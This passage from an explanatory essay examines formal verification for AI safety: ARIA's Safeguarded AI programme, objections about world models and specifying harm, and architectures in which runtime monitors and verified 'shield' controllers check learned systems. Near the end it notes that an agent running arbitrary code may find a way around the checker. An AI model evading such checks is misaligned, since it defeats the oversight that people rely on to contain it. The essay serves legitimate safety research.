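These correspond closely to the worst-case model, the specification and the verifier in the one-dimensional example. They differ in scale, because the world model would have to cover whatever the AI system can influence.

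Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million. ARIA originally planned to build mathematical tools, train specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as energy and supply chains. It hoped a successful demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a layer that allows only actions proved safe.

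In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised systems. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explained in the interview that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the training to the mathematical tools.

The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published its current thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA also acknowledges that it wrongly expected developers to keep high-risk AI systems from becoming openly available.

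The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, including systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. HACMS, an American defence research programme, had already shown that formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries people. Such proofs have so far taken a great deal of expert work. Tan reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, and AI could reduce that labour substantially.

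The programme runs until the end of 2027 and still intends to move on to physical systems. For now, its proofs will mostly concern software and hardware that AI helps to build or secure. They will not show that a frontier model is safe, which was closer to the original ambition.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. In his view, guarantees about physical behaviour can at best cover a rough approximation over a short time, and the most important threats, such as engineered diseases, involve biology far too complex to model.

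The first half of this argument is true of all engineering mathematics. A proof about a bridge is also a proof about a model, and engineers use safety margins to allow for differences between the model and the real bridge. A world model used in a proof must include everything that could happen, but it does not have to predict exactly what will. Ammann's thesis takes this approach. The programme aims to represent uncertainty that a single probability cannot capture, and to define safety relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. For a power grid, a specification might limit how much the system may increase the risk of a blackout. The thesis also calls for monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model.

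These measures have drawbacks. Suppose an AI system adds 0.1 per cent to the risk of a blackout under one plausible model of electricity demand and 8 per cent under another, and the data cannot rule out either. A sound guarantee then has to use 8 per cent. As the set of plausible models grows, the guarantee becomes weaker, until it permits no useful action. The corridor robot had this problem when nobody knew which cells were wet. Monitors help only partly, because by the time an observation contradicts the model, the proof has already stopped applying and the harm may have begun.

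Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the domain. Engineers have good models of power grids, aircraft and computer chips. But no one can write down a set of outcomes that is both complete and narrow enough to prove anything about how a conversation affects the person having it, or how a million conversations affect an election. Dickson's objection is strongest for general systems because they act in areas like these last two.

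### Can people specify the harms?

Even a perfect world model would not include a definition of harm. "The two aircraft never come within 150 metres of each other" is easy to formalise, but "the assistant never manipulates the user" is not, because people disagree about which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation.

Translating an idea into formal language is difficult even when its meaning is undisputed. IMO problems are short and precise, yet AlphaProof's translation process got only 60 per cent of them right in 2024. Current models are probably much better. But in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project that formalised a recent mathematical result, a team of expert mathematicians took a month to write just the statement of one key theorem in Lean, according to Tan.

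Ammann does not claim that verification removes this difficulty. She writes in her thesis that as machines take over more of the proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine with particular care. The programme is therefore funding tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected by a system can agree on which risks are acceptable.

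This would help where the specification is much shorter than the system it describes, because a page of requirements is easier to review than a million lines of code. It would help less if the specification had to be almost as complicated as the system. The typical SWE-Proof specification is already 117 lines long for a single problem in a Python project.

Supporters could also specify only a few severe harms and leave the rest to other methods. For example, developers might prove that an AI system controlling laboratory equipment never produces any substance on a list of dangerous ones. The proof would be valuable, but it would not cover dangerous substances that nobody had thought to list.

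### Does the gap in size matter?

AlphaProof's network has more than 40,000 times as many parameters as the transformer classifiers in the 2025 competition, and most verified control policies are even smaller than those classifiers. Leading language models are much larger than AlphaProof. If a guarantee for a general AI system required a proof about its network, this difference in size would make the guarantee impossible for the foreseeable future.

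Researchers who favour formal methods mostly accept this. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that verifying large models directly faces "severe scalability and specification challenges". For vehicles, drones and robots, they propose that the large model help interpret camera images and suggest plans, while smaller components with explicit interfaces make the decisions. Verifiers could then check those components and the contracts between them. During operation, a monitor would watch the learned controller and switch to a verified one when necessary, as a shield does.

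This makes the size of the network irrelevant to the verified part of the system. But like a shield that relies on a camera, the verified components still depend on a perception model that may miss an obstacle. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the perception model should report its uncertainty and flag inputs it does not recognise, but they acknowledge that some uncertainty will remain in open environments.

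The approach also requires every action with serious consequences to pass through the checker. This is feasible for a drone with four motors or an agent with a fixed list of tools. It is much harder for an AI system that writes freely to people, because its influence depends on what they do with the text. An agent that can run arbitrary code may also find a way around the checker, so the surrounding computer system has to be secure too. ARIA's projects on containing AI agents address this last problem. Engineers know how to specify the security of a computer system, unlike the behaviour of a language model.
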